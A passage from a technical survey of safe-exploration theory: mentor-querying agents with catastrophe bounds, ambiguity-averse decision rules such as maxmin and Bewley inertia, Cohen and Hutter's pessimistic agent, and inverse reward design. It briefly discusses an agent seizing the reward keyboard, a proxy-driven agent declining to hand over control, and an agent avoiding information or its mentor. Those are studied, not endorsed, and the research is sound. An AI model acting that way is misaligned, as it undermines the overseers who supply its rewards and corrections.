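The proof has three steps, which Plaut and colleagues call reductions because each turns one learning problem into an easier one. A run of a million time steps with one-dimensional states illustrates how they fit together. If we ignore constants and slowly growing factors, the theory gives about 32,000 random queries and a threshold $\epsilon$ of 0.001.

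The first reduction limits the number of mistakes, meaning steps where the learner's proposal differs from the mentor's action. Standard algorithms make few mistakes if they are given the right answer at every step. This algorithm gets it in only about one step in 32, so it makes about 32 times as many mistakes, which is still only about 32 in the whole run.

The second reduction limits the harm from each mistake. The agent follows a wrong proposal only if the mentor took the same action in a state at most 0.001 away. By local generalization, the mistake then changes the distribution of the next state by at most $0.001L$. With $L = 1$, the 32 mistakes together add at most about 0.032 to the chance of a catastrophe (any irreparable error).

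The third reduction turns this into a bound on reward. At any later step, there is at most about a 0.032 chance that the mistakes have taken the agent somewhere the mentor would not have gone. Even if every such departure were permanent and eliminated all future reward, the average loss would be about 0.032 per step. The 32 mistakes can also reduce immediate reward, but this loss is negligible over a million steps.

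The final theorem states that regret and queries both grow at most in proportion to

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}$$

apart from constants and, for regret, a factor of $\log T$. The exponent is always below 1, so both averages fall towards zero. The theorem also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is not too flexible, as measured by a finite VC dimension or a stricter relative of it. In the version with a finite VC dimension, the environment also cannot concentrate the next state too narrowly.

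An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025), shows why the limit on flexibility matters. It divides a line of possible inputs into many short sections, each with its own correct action, so knowing the right action in one section doesn't help the agent choose in the next. Suppose there are a million steps, 1,000 queries and about 32,000 sections. The agent has to guess in most sections and is wrong about half the time. With $L = 1$, each wrong guess adds a risk of only about 1 in 126,000, but half a million of them leave about a 2% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The mentor would certainly have avoided it. As the number of steps grows, any agent whose queries grow more slowly than the number of steps becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case.

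### The price of many dimensions

Dividing the bound by $T$ gives an average regret of $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$, again ignoring constants and the logarithm. The share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor follows the same formula.

| State dimension $n$ | Exponent | Average regret after a million steps | Steps needed for average regret of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 0.03 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 5/6 | 0.10 | 1 million |
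| 5 | 11/12 | 0.32 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 21/22 | 0.53 | $10^{22}$ |

Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with ten dimensions the bound allows the agent to lose more than half of the maximum reward while asking on more than half of its steps. The omitted factors make the bound even weaker. The natural logarithm of a million is about 14, which alone would raise the figure for one dimension from 0.03 to 0.44.

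These are upper limits for the worst case, and a real agent may do much better. The exponent comes from the number of queries needed to cover a space with $n$ dimensions. Plaut and colleagues note that an earlier bound for environments with only recoverable errors has the same exponent, so permanent errors may not add to it. They suggest that starting with recorded examples could improve the bounds significantly. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because it needs too much computation.

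### Kosoy's delegating agent

Kosoy had already proved that, in a much smaller kind of world, an agent can avoid traps with few requests for help. This world has finitely many states, and there are $N$ hypotheses, each describing both how the environment works and how an advisor behaves. The agent can *delegate* a step to the advisor, who then acts in its place, and the agent sees what the advisor did.

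The advisor has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys long-run value and that in every state it has at least a small fixed chance of taking the best action. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the plan that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Before each action, it checks whether every hypothesis still under consideration gives the advisor some chance of taking that action. If so, the agent goes ahead, and the action cannot be a trap provided that the true hypothesis is among those considered. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. This resembles El-Yaniv and Wiener's unanimity rule, but here the hypotheses must agree that the advisor might take the action.

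Kosoy's agent weights future rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$, so its effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With a horizon of a million steps, the bound gives an average regret of about 0.03 with about 32 delegations, if constants are ignored. Plaut and colleagues' agent, with one-dimensional states, would need about 32,000 queries for the same regret. Kosoy's agent can also surpass its advisor. If the advisor takes the best action one time in ten and a safe but mediocre one otherwise, the agent still approaches the best possible reward over long horizons. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agent comes close to the mentor's performance.

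But the constants are large. For a guarantee that covers every hypothesis, they grow with $N^{3/2}$, so 100 hypotheses multiply the regret bound by 1,000. Bringing the bound back to 0.03 would then require a horizon of about $10^{18}$ steps. Plaut and colleagues also object that an agent with finitely many states can eventually ask about each one, and that updating beliefs over a realistic range of hypotheses is computationally infeasible.

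*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that instead hands control to a mentor when its estimate of future value falls below a threshold. Starting from any of the first $T$ steps, with roughly $T^{2/3}$ exceptions, the agent does nearly as well as its best mentor would from the same point. Over a million steps, the exceptions come to about 10,000, or 1%. This trigger can fail if the reward is a decoupled proxy, because the estimate can stay high while the outcome gets worse, and the agent will not hand over control.

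### When a concept splits

Plaut and colleagues' agent avoids that problem because it never uses a reward. It behaves the same way whichever reward function is right, so the bound holds for all of them. An undefined goal does not stop it, and it has no proxy to exploit. When the goal is ambiguous, it does nearly as well as the mentor under every interpretation. Its performance then depends on whether it asks in the right states and whether the mentor's answers are good.

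The first condition is most likely to fail where a concept splits. In the 1960s, two patients on ventilators might have had the same pulse, temperature and blood pressure, even though one could recover and the other's brain had been destroyed. A doctor might continue treating the first patient and switch off the second patient's ventilator. An agent that records only circulation and breathing would see two nearly identical states. After watching the doctor switch off the second patient's ventilator, it might switch off the first patient's without asking.

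Local generalization rules this case out by assumption. If two actions have completely different results, the statistical distance between those results is 1, so the states in which the mentor chooses them must be at least $1/L$ apart. A mentor can choose different actions in two very close states only if the choice makes little difference there. If the stakes are high, either the states must be clearly separated or $L$ must be large, and the regret bound grows in proportion to $L$. If the two patients are 0.01 apart, $L$ must be at least 100. With one-dimensional states, the agent would then need $10^{14}$ steps instead of a million to reach the same average regret of 0.03.

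Plaut and colleagues reply to a version of this objection. If the risk from a spot on an X-ray jumped at 3 mm, they write, a naive encoding that treats size as a single dimension might violate the assumption. A better encoding would place the 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots far apart, because they would not really be similar. The agent only needs to measure how far the current state is from states it has asked about. They consider this easier than constructing the encoding, which the agent does not need to know.

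This is a good reply when someone already knows which differences matter. It is weaker when a goal breaks down, because judging which patients are similar depends on the concept in dispute. Before the ventilator, designers would have had little reason to include brain activity in the encoding. They could record every difference they can measure, which would make new kinds of patient more likely to look unfamiliar. But each added feature may add a dimension, and going from one dimension to ten raises the average regret in the table from 0.03 to 0.53. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm needs perfect distances and that reliably detecting unfamiliar inputs remains an open problem. They also leave open whether existing detectors measure the kind of distance that local generalization requires.

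Some assumption like this is unavoidable. The catastrophe paper proves that without local generalization, the agent cannot avoid disaster even when the mentor's behavior is very simple. In the proof, the mentor takes the same action on every input outside one narrow band, and any mistake is fatal. Suppose the band is one of 32,000 equal sections and the agent makes 1,000 queries over a million steps. The queries have at most about a 3% chance of finding the band, but about 32 inputs will fall inside it. When a concept splits, the old rule can similarly work almost everywhere, with nothing to mark the region where it fails.

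### When the mentor does not know either

An agent that always asks at the right moment still depends on the mentor's answers. A mentor who knows which reading the designers intend can resolve an ambiguity, for example by showing the mouse the way to the cheese in a maze where the cheese is not in the corner. But a doctor in 1960 with a brain-dead patient had no settled concept to apply, so the doctor could not have resolved the ambiguity for an agent. An agent that copied the doctor would still have had low regret, because regret measures only the distance from the mentor. The protocol also gives the mentor no way to answer "I don't know" unless waiting is one of the available actions.

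Learning to defer, like Chow's rule, makes sense only if there is a right label. Kosoy's theorem requires an advisor who never destroys long-run value, but whether switching off a ventilator destroys value depends on the definition of death. The same advisor could therefore meet the requirement under one definition and fail it under another.

The mentor may also change their mind. Plaut and colleagues assume a fixed policy, which always gives the same answer in the same state. But a doctor who adopted the Harvard committee's criterion in 1968 would have begun to treat some patients differently, and the agent's older records would then contain answers the doctor no longer gave. Mou and colleagues allow the expert's accuracy to change over time, but they assume that the right labels stay the same. None of these theories gives the agent a way to tell whether a mentor's answers changed because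 the mentor was tired or because the mentor had revised a concept.

Plaut and colleagues allow for a mentor who is not the best possible, but they argue that high-stakes applications should use one who is almost always safe. If there is no such mentor, they suggest, "perhaps that application should be avoided altogether". Designers can follow this advice before they deploy a system, but it is less useful if the mentor was safe in all the familiar cases and the new case arises only after deployment, as when doctors already had patients on ventilators. The theory also assumes that the mentor always has time to answer, though real supervisors can be overloaded. Finally, it assumes that the agent will keep following its rule for asking, whereas in the off-switch game the agent must defer because it is uncertain about what people want.

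## Ambiguity aversion and maxmin expected utility

An agent that cannot reach a mentor has to choose for itself. In the earlier table of readings and plans, the agent gave reading R1 a probability of 0.8 and so picked plan A, but nothing in the example justified the 0.8. Decision theorists use the word *ambiguity* for uncertainty that an agent cannot express as one probability distribution. This differs from having an ambiguous goal, though an agent can face both problems at once. Their best-known rule for ambiguity is *maxmin expected utility*, which selects the option whose lowest expected utility over a set of distributions is highest. The rule copes well with unknown probabilities, so one might also apply it to unknown goals.

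### Ellsberg's urn

In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), Daniel Ellsberg asked readers to imagine an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball at random. The reader chooses first between bets I and II, then between bets III and IV.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black (0 to 60) | Yellow (the rest of the 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
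| I | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| II | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| III | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| IV | $0 | $100 | $100 |

People very often prefer I to II and IV to III, but no probabilities fit both choices. Let $r$, $b$ and $y$ be someone's probabilities for the three colours. If they maximize expected utility, preferring I to II requires $r > b$, and preferring IV to III requires $b + y > r + y$, which means $b > r$.

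The choices break an axiom that the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle. It requires that a choice between two options ignore any event in which both pay the same. Bets III and IV are bets I and II with $100 added to the yellow column, so anyone who prefers I to II should also prefer III to IV. Ellsberg's evidence was informal, but many of the people he asked kept to their choices after thinking the axioms through, including Savage, at least when Ellsberg last asked him.

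Gilboa and Marinacci (2011), in *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, give a reason not to dismiss ambiguity aversion as a mistake. They describe a 70-year-old smoker who uses five online calculators to estimate his ten-year risk of heart disease. The estimates range from 25% to 53%. Savage's axioms imply that he should act on a single probability but don't determine which one, and basing a serious decision on an arbitrarily chosen number is not obviously rational.

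Simple pessimism does not explain the choices either. Every bet in the table pays $0 at worst, so a person who looked only at the worst outcome would be indifferent between them. People who make Ellsberg's choices use the one probability they know, the one-third chance of red.

### A set of distributions instead of one

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, represent such an agent with a utility function $u$ and a set $C$ of probability distributions. The agent values an option $f$ at

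$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

and chooses the option with the highest value. For the urn, let $C$ contain every distribution that gives red a probability of 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. If winning has a utility of 1 and losing 0, a bet's expected utility is its chance of winning.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lowest chance |
|---|---|---|
| I (red) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| II (black) | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
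| III (red or yellow) | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| IV (black or yellow) | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The agent prefers I to II and IV to III, as Ellsberg's subjects did. It makes the same choices with a narrower set of priors, in which the probability of black is between 1/6 and 1/2.

Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent follows this rule exactly when its preferences satisfy a few axioms. Most are standard, such as the requirement that the agent can rank any two options and ranks them consistently. The other two concern mixtures, in which a coin toss decides which of two bets will pay.

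Under the classical independence axiom, an agent that prefers one bet to another should still prefer it after each is mixed with the same third bet. Ellsberg's subjects, who prefer betting on red to betting on black, have a reason to violate this axiom. An equal mixture of the bets on black and yellow gives a 1/3 chance of winning whatever the urn contains, because the two bets hedge each other. An equal mixture of the bets on red and yellow gives a chance that could be as low as 1/6, so mixing reverses the preference. *Certainty independence* therefore applies the axiom only when the third option is a fixed payoff, which cannot act as a hedge.

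*Uncertainty aversion* means that an agent indifferent between two bets likes a mixture of them at least as much as either. The maxmin agent values a bet on black and a bet on yellow at 0 each, but values the coin toss between them at 1/3, the same as a bet on red.

The theorem also shows that the agent's preferences determine the set $C$ completely, as long as the agent is not indifferent between all options. The preferences determine $u$ only up to the choice of a zero and a unit, as with a temperature scale. This choice does not affect the decisions of an agent with one utility function.

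### Staying with the status quo

Maxmin always produces a ranking. The economist Truman Bewley instead let some options go unranked. As *Knightian Uncertainty and Expected Utility Theory* (2000) explains, this could lead an agent into a series of inconsistent decisions, so Bewley added an assumption of inertia. The agent keeps the status quo $s$ unless some alternative $f$ is better under every distribution in the set:

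$$\text{leave } s \text{ for } f \text{ only if } \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)] > \mathbb{E}_P[u(s)] \text{ for every } P \in C$$

Suppose an agent holds a ticket that pays $100 on black, and someone offers to exchange it for a ticket on red. Red is more likely than black if the urn holds fewer than 30 black balls and less likely if it holds more. Bewley's agent compares the two tickets under each possible mix of balls. Neither ticket is better under every mix, so the agent keeps the black ticket, and it would also have kept a red ticket if it had started with one. A maxmin agent would swap black for red because it takes the worst case for each ticket separately.

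Bewley's rule is a formal account of abstention. Unlike Chow's rule, it requires neither a penalty for abstaining nor a probability of being right. It is closer to the unanimity rule of El-Yaniv and Wiener, except that an option only has to beat the status quo under every distribution, not be the best one available. Its weaknesses are that the agent's choice depends on where it starts, and that the rule does not pick between options that beat the status quo but not one another.

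### A middle course

A maxmin agent gives full weight to the worst distribution in its set and none to the others. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, let the agent weigh the distributions instead. The agent has a second-level probability $\mu$ over the distributions $\pi$ that it considers relevant, and it values an option at

$$V(f) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[\varphi\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[u(f)]\big)\big]$$

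The function $\varphi$ represents the agent's attitude to ambiguity. If $\varphi$ is a straight line, the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility. If it flattens at higher values, the agent dislikes not knowing which distribution is right.

For example, suppose the agent thinks the 60 balls are equally likely to be all black or all yellow, and $\varphi$ is the square root. The bet on black has a winning chance of either 2/3 or 0, so $V = \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.41$, the same value as a known 1/6 chance of winning. An expected-utility agent would treat this bet as a 1/3 chance, and a maxmin agent would treat it as a chance of 0. The agent still makes Ellsberg's choices, preferring red (0.58) to black (0.41) and black or yellow (0.82) to red or yellow (0.79). As $\varphi$ becomes more sharply curved, the agent approaches maxmin, which Klibanoff and colleagues describe as the extreme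 case of infinite ambiguity aversion.

### Readings in place of colours

To apply maxmin to an ambiguous goal, treat each reading as a possible state of the world, like the colour of a ball, and each plan's scores as its payoffs. If the agent has no idea which reading is right, its set contains every distribution over R1 and R2, and a plan's lowest expected score is simply its lowest score. Plans A and B could each score −20, waiting scores 0, and plan C scores 3. With asking unavailable, the agent picks C. (Asking would bring 9 under either reading, 10 from the right plan minus the cost of 1.)

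This seems sensible, since both readings rate C above waiting. But now add 25 to every score in the R2 column.

| Option | Score if R1 is right | Score if R2 is right, plus 25 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Plan B | −20 | 35 | −20 |
| Plan C | 3 | 28 | 3 |
| Wait | 0 | 25 | 0 |

R2 still represents the same preferences, since it ranks the options B, C, wait, A, with the same gaps between them. Yet the agent now picks A, the plan R2 ranks last.

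Ellsberg's subjects also changed their choice when a constant was added to one column, but they had a reason to. The extra $100 on yellow was money, and it turned a bet on black into a bet with known odds. The extra 25 doesn't correspond to anything, because each reading has its own utility function with an arbitrary zero and unit. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem covers an agent with one utility function and unknown probabilities, so it doesn't show how to put two utility functions on a common scale.

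Maximizing the expected score avoids only half of the problem. With probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, adding 25 to every score in the R2 column raises each option's expected score by 5, so A still ranks first. But doubling the original R2 scores lowers A's expected score from 4 to 0 and raises C's from 3 to 3.6, so the agent switches to C. Averaging therefore needs a common unit across readings, while maxmin over a set of distributions generally needs a common zero as well.

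Bewley's rule needs less information about how the readings compare than either of the other rules. It uses only the difference between an option and the status quo, so adding a constant to a column has no effect. If the set contains every distribution over the readings, the units do not matter either, because an option then passes only if it is better than waiting under every reading. C passes on any scale, and A and B fail. This is an advantage when nobody knows how to compare the readings, but the agent would refuse plan A even if R2 were very unlikely and A were only slightly worse than waiting under R2.

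### Where a common scale could come from

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* shows why a fixed exchange rate between the readings may work in familiar cases but fail later. Suppose a system trades off people's total wellbeing against their average wellbeing at a rate that seems right for the present population. If technology then allows a far larger population, the total can grow so much that the average no longer affects the decision. Eckersley finds the same problem in more sophisticated ways of combining objectives, including imaginary parliaments of ethical theories and a "softmin", which gives priority to whichever objective is doing worst.

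The agent can also set the scale from the options themselves, rescaling each reading so that the best available option scores 1 and the worst scores 0. In the original table, C then scores 0.77 under both readings and maxmin picks it. Shifting or stretching the columns beforehand does not change this result. Alternatively, the agent could minimize its greatest *regret*, the gap between an option's score and the best score available under the same reading. C's greatest regret is 7, compared with 10 for waiting and 30 for A or B. Adding a constant to a column does not change regret, but stretching the column does.

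Under both methods, the choice depends on which other options are available. For example, adding a reckless plan D that scores 40 under R1 and −100 under R2 makes the agent switch from C to A, even though neither method chooses D. With D included, A's lowest rescaled score is 0.5 and C's is 0.38. A's greatest regret is still 30, but C's rises to 37.

Familiar cases may provide a better common scale, because two readings of one goal agree on them by definition. Suppose both score a patient's full recovery at 100 and an undisputed death at 0. These values fix the zero and the unit for both readings, so adding 25 to R2 would make it disagree with the other reading about familiar patients. This works if the designers gave the agent actual scores. If the agent inferred the goal from people's choices, it knows only that the readings rank familiar outcomes alike, and it has to assume that a recovery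 matters equally under both. Even on a shared scale, one reading can assign an enormous loss to something new and so determine every choice.

Eckersley prefers to leave some outcomes unranked, as Bewley does, and lists what an agent might do when it faces them, though he considers none of these responses ideal. The agent could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random, look harder for a clearly better option, treat the options as equally good, or do research to break the tie.

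### Changing plans after partial news

The longest-running objection to maxmin is about decisions made over time. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009), in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, argue that Ellsberg's choices stop looking reasonable once the agent has to make a second decision. Suppose someone draws a ball, hides it, and will tell the agent whether it is yellow. Before being told, the agent prefers bet IV (black or yellow) to bet III (red or yellow).

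If the ball is yellow, both bets win. If the agent learns that it is not, it updates each distribution in its set by Bayes' rule. If the urn had no black balls, the ball is certainly red, and if it had 60, the chance of red is 1/3. The lowest chance of winning is now 1/3 for red and 0 for black, so the agent prefers red, although it planned to bet on black before learning that the ball was not yellow.

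This can cost the agent money. Suppose it already holds bet III. For $1 it can buy the right to choose between red and black after learning whether the ball is yellow, with yellow still winning either way. It pays, because it intends to choose black and end up with bet IV. But if it learns that the ball is not yellow, it chooses red. Whatever the colour of the ball, it ends up with the payoff of bet III minus $1.

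An agent that foresees its change of mind avoids this trap by refusing to hear the news. If it can commit to bet IV without hearing anything, its lowest expected winnings are about $67. If it hears the news first, it will choose bet III, worth about $33. It would therefore pay up to about $33 to avoid hearing the news. Al-Najjar and Weinstein think a rational agent should be embarrassed by this.

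They also reject Hanany and Klibanoff's remedy, in which the agent sticks to its original plan and adjusts its beliefs to fit. Suppose the agent can bet on red or black after learning that the ball is not yellow, and can first buy a separate bet that pays $100 if the ball is yellow. If the yellow bet costs $30, the agent buys it and plans to choose black. If it costs $40, the agent declines it and plans to choose red. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, it faces the same choice between red and black in both cases, but its decision depends on whether it has already paid for the yellow bet. To justify choosing black after paying, it has to stop considering urns with fewer than 15 black balls, even though no evidence has ruled them out.

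Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, replies that the agent does not dislike information as such. It refuses the news because refusing lets it commit to a plan, and in this example it values that commitment more than the information. If it could bind itself to any plan in advance, news could never hurt it, because it could always commit to ignoring the news. Siniscalchi argues that a theory can fully have at most two of three properties: it allows every attitude to ambiguity, it lets agents judge each decision only by what can still happen, and it makes them carry out their original plans.

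The two sides disagree about whether an ambiguity-averse agent can rationally wish to bind itself. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept this wish in a smoker who throws away cigarettes, because the craving is a physical fact. They argue that a way of handling ambiguity, by contrast, is a model that the agent made and can revise. Siniscalchi answers that if the agent has reflected on its preferences and kept them, an objection to the result only expresses the critic's own taste. This is a fair defence of a person's preferences, but it is weaker as advice to designers, who have to decide whether they want an agent that gives something up to avoid evidence.

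Epstein and Schneider (2002), in *Recursive Multiple-Priors*, keep the agent consistent by restricting its set of distributions. They prove that a maxmin agent carries out its plans exactly when it updates each distribution separately and the set is *rectangular*. A set is rectangular if, whenever the agent takes the probabilities of the news from one distribution in the set and the probabilities after the news from others, the combined distribution is also in the set.

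Requiring a rectangular set reverses Ellsberg's second choice in the urn example. With 60 black balls, the news is certain to be "not yellow". With 60 yellow balls, any ball that is not yellow must be red. A rectangular set must therefore include the combination of the two, an urn with only red balls, although the agent knows that just 30 of the 90 are red. The lowest chance of winning is then 0 for bet IV and 1/3 for bet III, so the agent chooses bet III. Epstein and Schneider concede the reversal in their own version of the example. They reply that the set used for choosing need not be a list of what the agent thinks possible, and that a rectangular set is natural in many problems where uncertainty resolves one step at a time. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object that a theory of rational choice should not be limited to the kinds of news for which it works well.

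Similar restrictions apply to other models. Savochkin, Shklyaev and Galatenko (2022), in *Dynamic Consistency and Rectangularity for the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, find that the smooth model also needs a condition like rectangularity. Marinacci, Principi and Stanca (2023), in *Recursive Preferences and Ambiguity Attitudes*, show that in standard problems of consumption over time, agents who value plans recursively must have constant absolute ambiguity aversion, which roughly means that their wariness of ambiguity cannot change as they become better off.

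When a goal is ambiguous, whether a maxmin agent has a reason to avoid asking its mentor depends on how much the answer would reveal. If the mentor names the right reading, no ambiguity remains and the agent has no reason to avoid asking. But if the mentor only rules out one of three readings, the agent is in the same position as someone told that the ball is not yellow, and a maxmin agent that foresaw this might prefer not to ask.

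### Who chooses the set

Critics can also object that the agent's decision depends entirely on the set of probabilities it uses. If an agent facing the original table thinks the probability of R1 is around 0.8, its set might run from 0.7 to 0.9 or from 0.78 to 0.82. With the wider set, plan A's lowest expected score is 1, and the agent picks C. With the narrower set, A's lowest expected score is 3.4, and the agent picks A. The choice switches when the set's lower end is about 0.77, and the table gives a designer no basis for putting the lower end above or below that number.

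Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem recovers the set from preferences that an agent already has, so it does not help a designer who wants the set in order to decide what the agent's preferences should be. Klibanoff and colleagues add that a wide set may mean that the agent knows little or that it is very cautious, and that the agent's choices do not show which. Their model separates knowledge from caution, but the designer then has to supply both $\mu$ and $\varphi$.

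Gilboa and Marinacci's example of the smoker suggests a reply. A single probability also has to be chosen, and when five calculators disagree, that choice is more arbitrary than using the range of their estimates, 25% to 53%. The set of probabilities for the urn is even less arbitrary, because it follows from a count of the balls.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein suggest a different source for the caution. In ordinary life, a person who offers a bet often knows the odds or can influence them, so it is wise to assume the worst. They argue that Ellsberg's subjects carry this habit over to an urn that nobody is manipulating. Their argument supports worst-case planning against an adversary, such as the one who attacked SelectiveNet. It gives less support when a concept has split, as "dead" did, because nobody chose the word's meaning to make doctors fail.

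An agent can also let experience narrow the set. Someone who could draw from Ellsberg's urn many times, returning the ball each time, would learn the proportion of black balls, and the ambiguity would disappear. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) gives the smooth model a foundation for cases like this, where the agent believes that data could reveal the true distribution. Agents that learn while planning for the worst, such as pessimistic and infra-Bayesian agents, can also become less cautious as they rule out possibilities. But examining more patients on ventilators would not have shown which reading of "dead" was right, because a set of readings like that narrows only when people make a decision.

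## Agents that plan for the worst case they consider plausible

Maxmin expected utility does not specify where the agent's set of distributions comes from. A learning agent can take the set from its own beliefs, keeping the hypotheses that still have a fair chance of being true and dropping others as evidence comes in. Cohen and Hutter (2020) describe such an agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* and prove that it will probably not be the first to cause a disaster, even if nobody has told it what would count as one.

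### Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent

The agent starts with a list of *world-models*, which may be infinite. Each world-model gives probabilities for the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent gives every model a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step, it chooses a policy as follows:

1. Rank the world-models by their current weight.
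2. Take models from the top of the ranking until their combined weight exceeds a fraction $\beta$, which the designers set.
3. For each policy, find the lowest expected return under any of these models.
4. Choose the policy whose lowest expected return is highest.

As a formula:

$$\pi^\beta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}^\beta} V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}^\beta$ is the set of selected models, and $V^\pi_\nu$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ if model $\nu$ is true. Returns lie between 0 and 1 and give later rewards less weight.

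An invented example with three world-models shows how $\beta$ changes the choice.

| Policy | Model 1 (weight 0.70) | Model 2 (weight 0.25) | Model 3 (weight 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variation | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0 |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the agent considers only model 1 and takes the shortcut. With $\beta = 0.9$, it also considers model 2, under which the shortcut earns only 0.2, so it chooses the variation. With $\beta = 0.96$, it considers all three models and keeps to the routine, which earns at least 0.5 under each. An ordinary Bayesian agent, which averages over the models, would choose the variation. A low $\beta$ can make the agent bolder than that, because it then considers only the most probable model.

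Pessimism discourages exploration, so the agent also has a mentor who can act in its place. To decide whether to hand over control, the agent randomly draws a world-model and a guess about how the mentor behaves, each according to its weight. It then calculates what the mentor would earn if both were right. It hands over control if this exceeds its own pessimistic value by more than a random positive margin, or if its pessimistic value is zero.

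Suppose $\beta = 0.96$ and the draw implies that the mentor would take the variation and earn 0.8, which is 0.3 more than the routine guarantees. If the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, the agent hands over to the mentor with a probability of 15%. Suppose the mentor then takes the variation, and models 1 and 2 gave the result a probability of 0.8 while model 3 gave it 0.3. Model 3's weight falls to about 0.02. The other two models now hold 98% of the total weight, more than $\beta$, so the agent drops model 3 and, if the returns are still those in the table, takes the variation itself.

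### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove that, in the long run, the agent's expected return at least approaches the mentor's and may exceed it. They also prove that the probability that the agent asks for help falls to zero. Neither result bounds how long this takes. Cohen and Hutter note that regret bounds are impossible in environments this general, because of traps like the one in the Heaven or Hell problem.

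The safety result covers any event $E$ that a program with set limits on time and memory can recognize from the record of actions, observations and rewards. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent will very probably never be the first to cause $E$.

The proof uses a copy of the true world-model, changed only so that every reward after $E$ is zero. Until $E$ happens, the copy predicts exactly as well as the true model, so no evidence can reduce its weight relative to the true model's. If $\beta$ is high enough, the copy stays in the set. Any policy that would cause $E$ immediately then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent prefers any policy with a higher value. If every policy has a pessimistic value of zero, the agent hands over to the mentor.

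Let $w_E$ be the copy's prior weight. Then:

$$\Pr(\text{the agent is the first to cause } E) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

If $w_E$ is one in a million, $\beta$ must be at least 0.99999999 to keep this probability below 1%. Designers can relax the requirement by letting the mentor act alone at first. The true model should then gain weight, and the copy gains weight along with it as long as $E$ has not happened.

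Cohen and Hutter also give an informal argument about an ambiguous goal. Suppose human operators judge the agent's work and type its rewards on a keyboard. The goals "satisfy the operators" and "get the right keys pressed" fit the agent's experience equally well. An ordinary agent might try seizing the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that considers both goals plausible values seizing the keyboard no more highly than it would under the first goal alone, and that value is presumably low. It therefore looks for a plan that does well under both.

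### What counts as unprecedented

The theorems assume that the true world is among the agent's world-models and that the mentor's policy is among its guesses. Cohen and Hutter can satisfy the first condition by including every computable world-model, but no real computer could weigh them all, so the agent is practical only when its class of models is very simple. In an AI Alignment Forum post with the same title, Cohen (michaelcohen, 2020) suggests an approximation in which an adversary searches for a simple world-model that fits past observations but makes the agent's plan look bad. He warns that such shortcuts might invalidate the safety results.

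The guarantee also depends on how one describes events. Every step is unprecedented under some description, such as being the first to happen at that exact moment, so an agent that avoided all novelty could never act. Cohen and Hutter's agent reliably avoids only events that lead to disaster in models with enough weight. If its prior favours simple models, these are the events with short descriptions, and avoiding a more complicated disaster requires a higher $\beta$.

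Suppose the mentor is a doctor who has switched off a brain-dead patient's ventilator. This sets a precedent for switching off a ventilator while the heart is beating, but not for switching off the ventilator of someone who could recover, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably avoid doing that. Unlike Plaut and colleagues' agent, it does not need to measure how similar the two patients are, but it must still be able to tell them apart from its observations.

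The theorem covers only the first occurrence of an event. Once the mentor has caused it, even by mistake, the agent may repeat it. Delayed harm is harder to cover. Taking an action that will probably lead to a disaster later counts as an event, but recognizing such an action may take far more computation than recognizing the disaster itself.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

Cohen and Hutter's agent observes rewards while it runs, so it can learn whether something new is good by seeing what reward the mentor gets from it. Many robots instead use a reward function that a designer wrote in advance. If a robot meets something the designer never considered, the function may return a meaningless number.

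*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes that a robot treat its reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted. The function shows which behaviour the designer considered good in the training environment but may show nothing about other environments.

The reward for a path is $w^\top \phi$, where $\phi$ counts features of the path, such as steps on dirt or grass, and $w$ gives the value of each. The designer states some weights $\tilde w$. The robot works out how it would behave in the training environment if it followed them, and records the average feature counts $\tilde\phi$. The probability that the true weights are $w$ is then:

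$$P(w \mid \tilde w) \propto \frac{\exp(k\, w^\top \tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\, P(w)$$

$P(w)$ is the prior, and $k$ represents how good the robot assumes the designer is at writing reward functions. $Z(w)$ is a normalizing term that accounts for how well other stated rewards would have served someone with true weights $w$. If the training environment contains no lava, the lava count is zero for every possible behaviour there. The weight on lava then doesn't affect the fraction, so the robot learns nothing about that weight beyond the prior.

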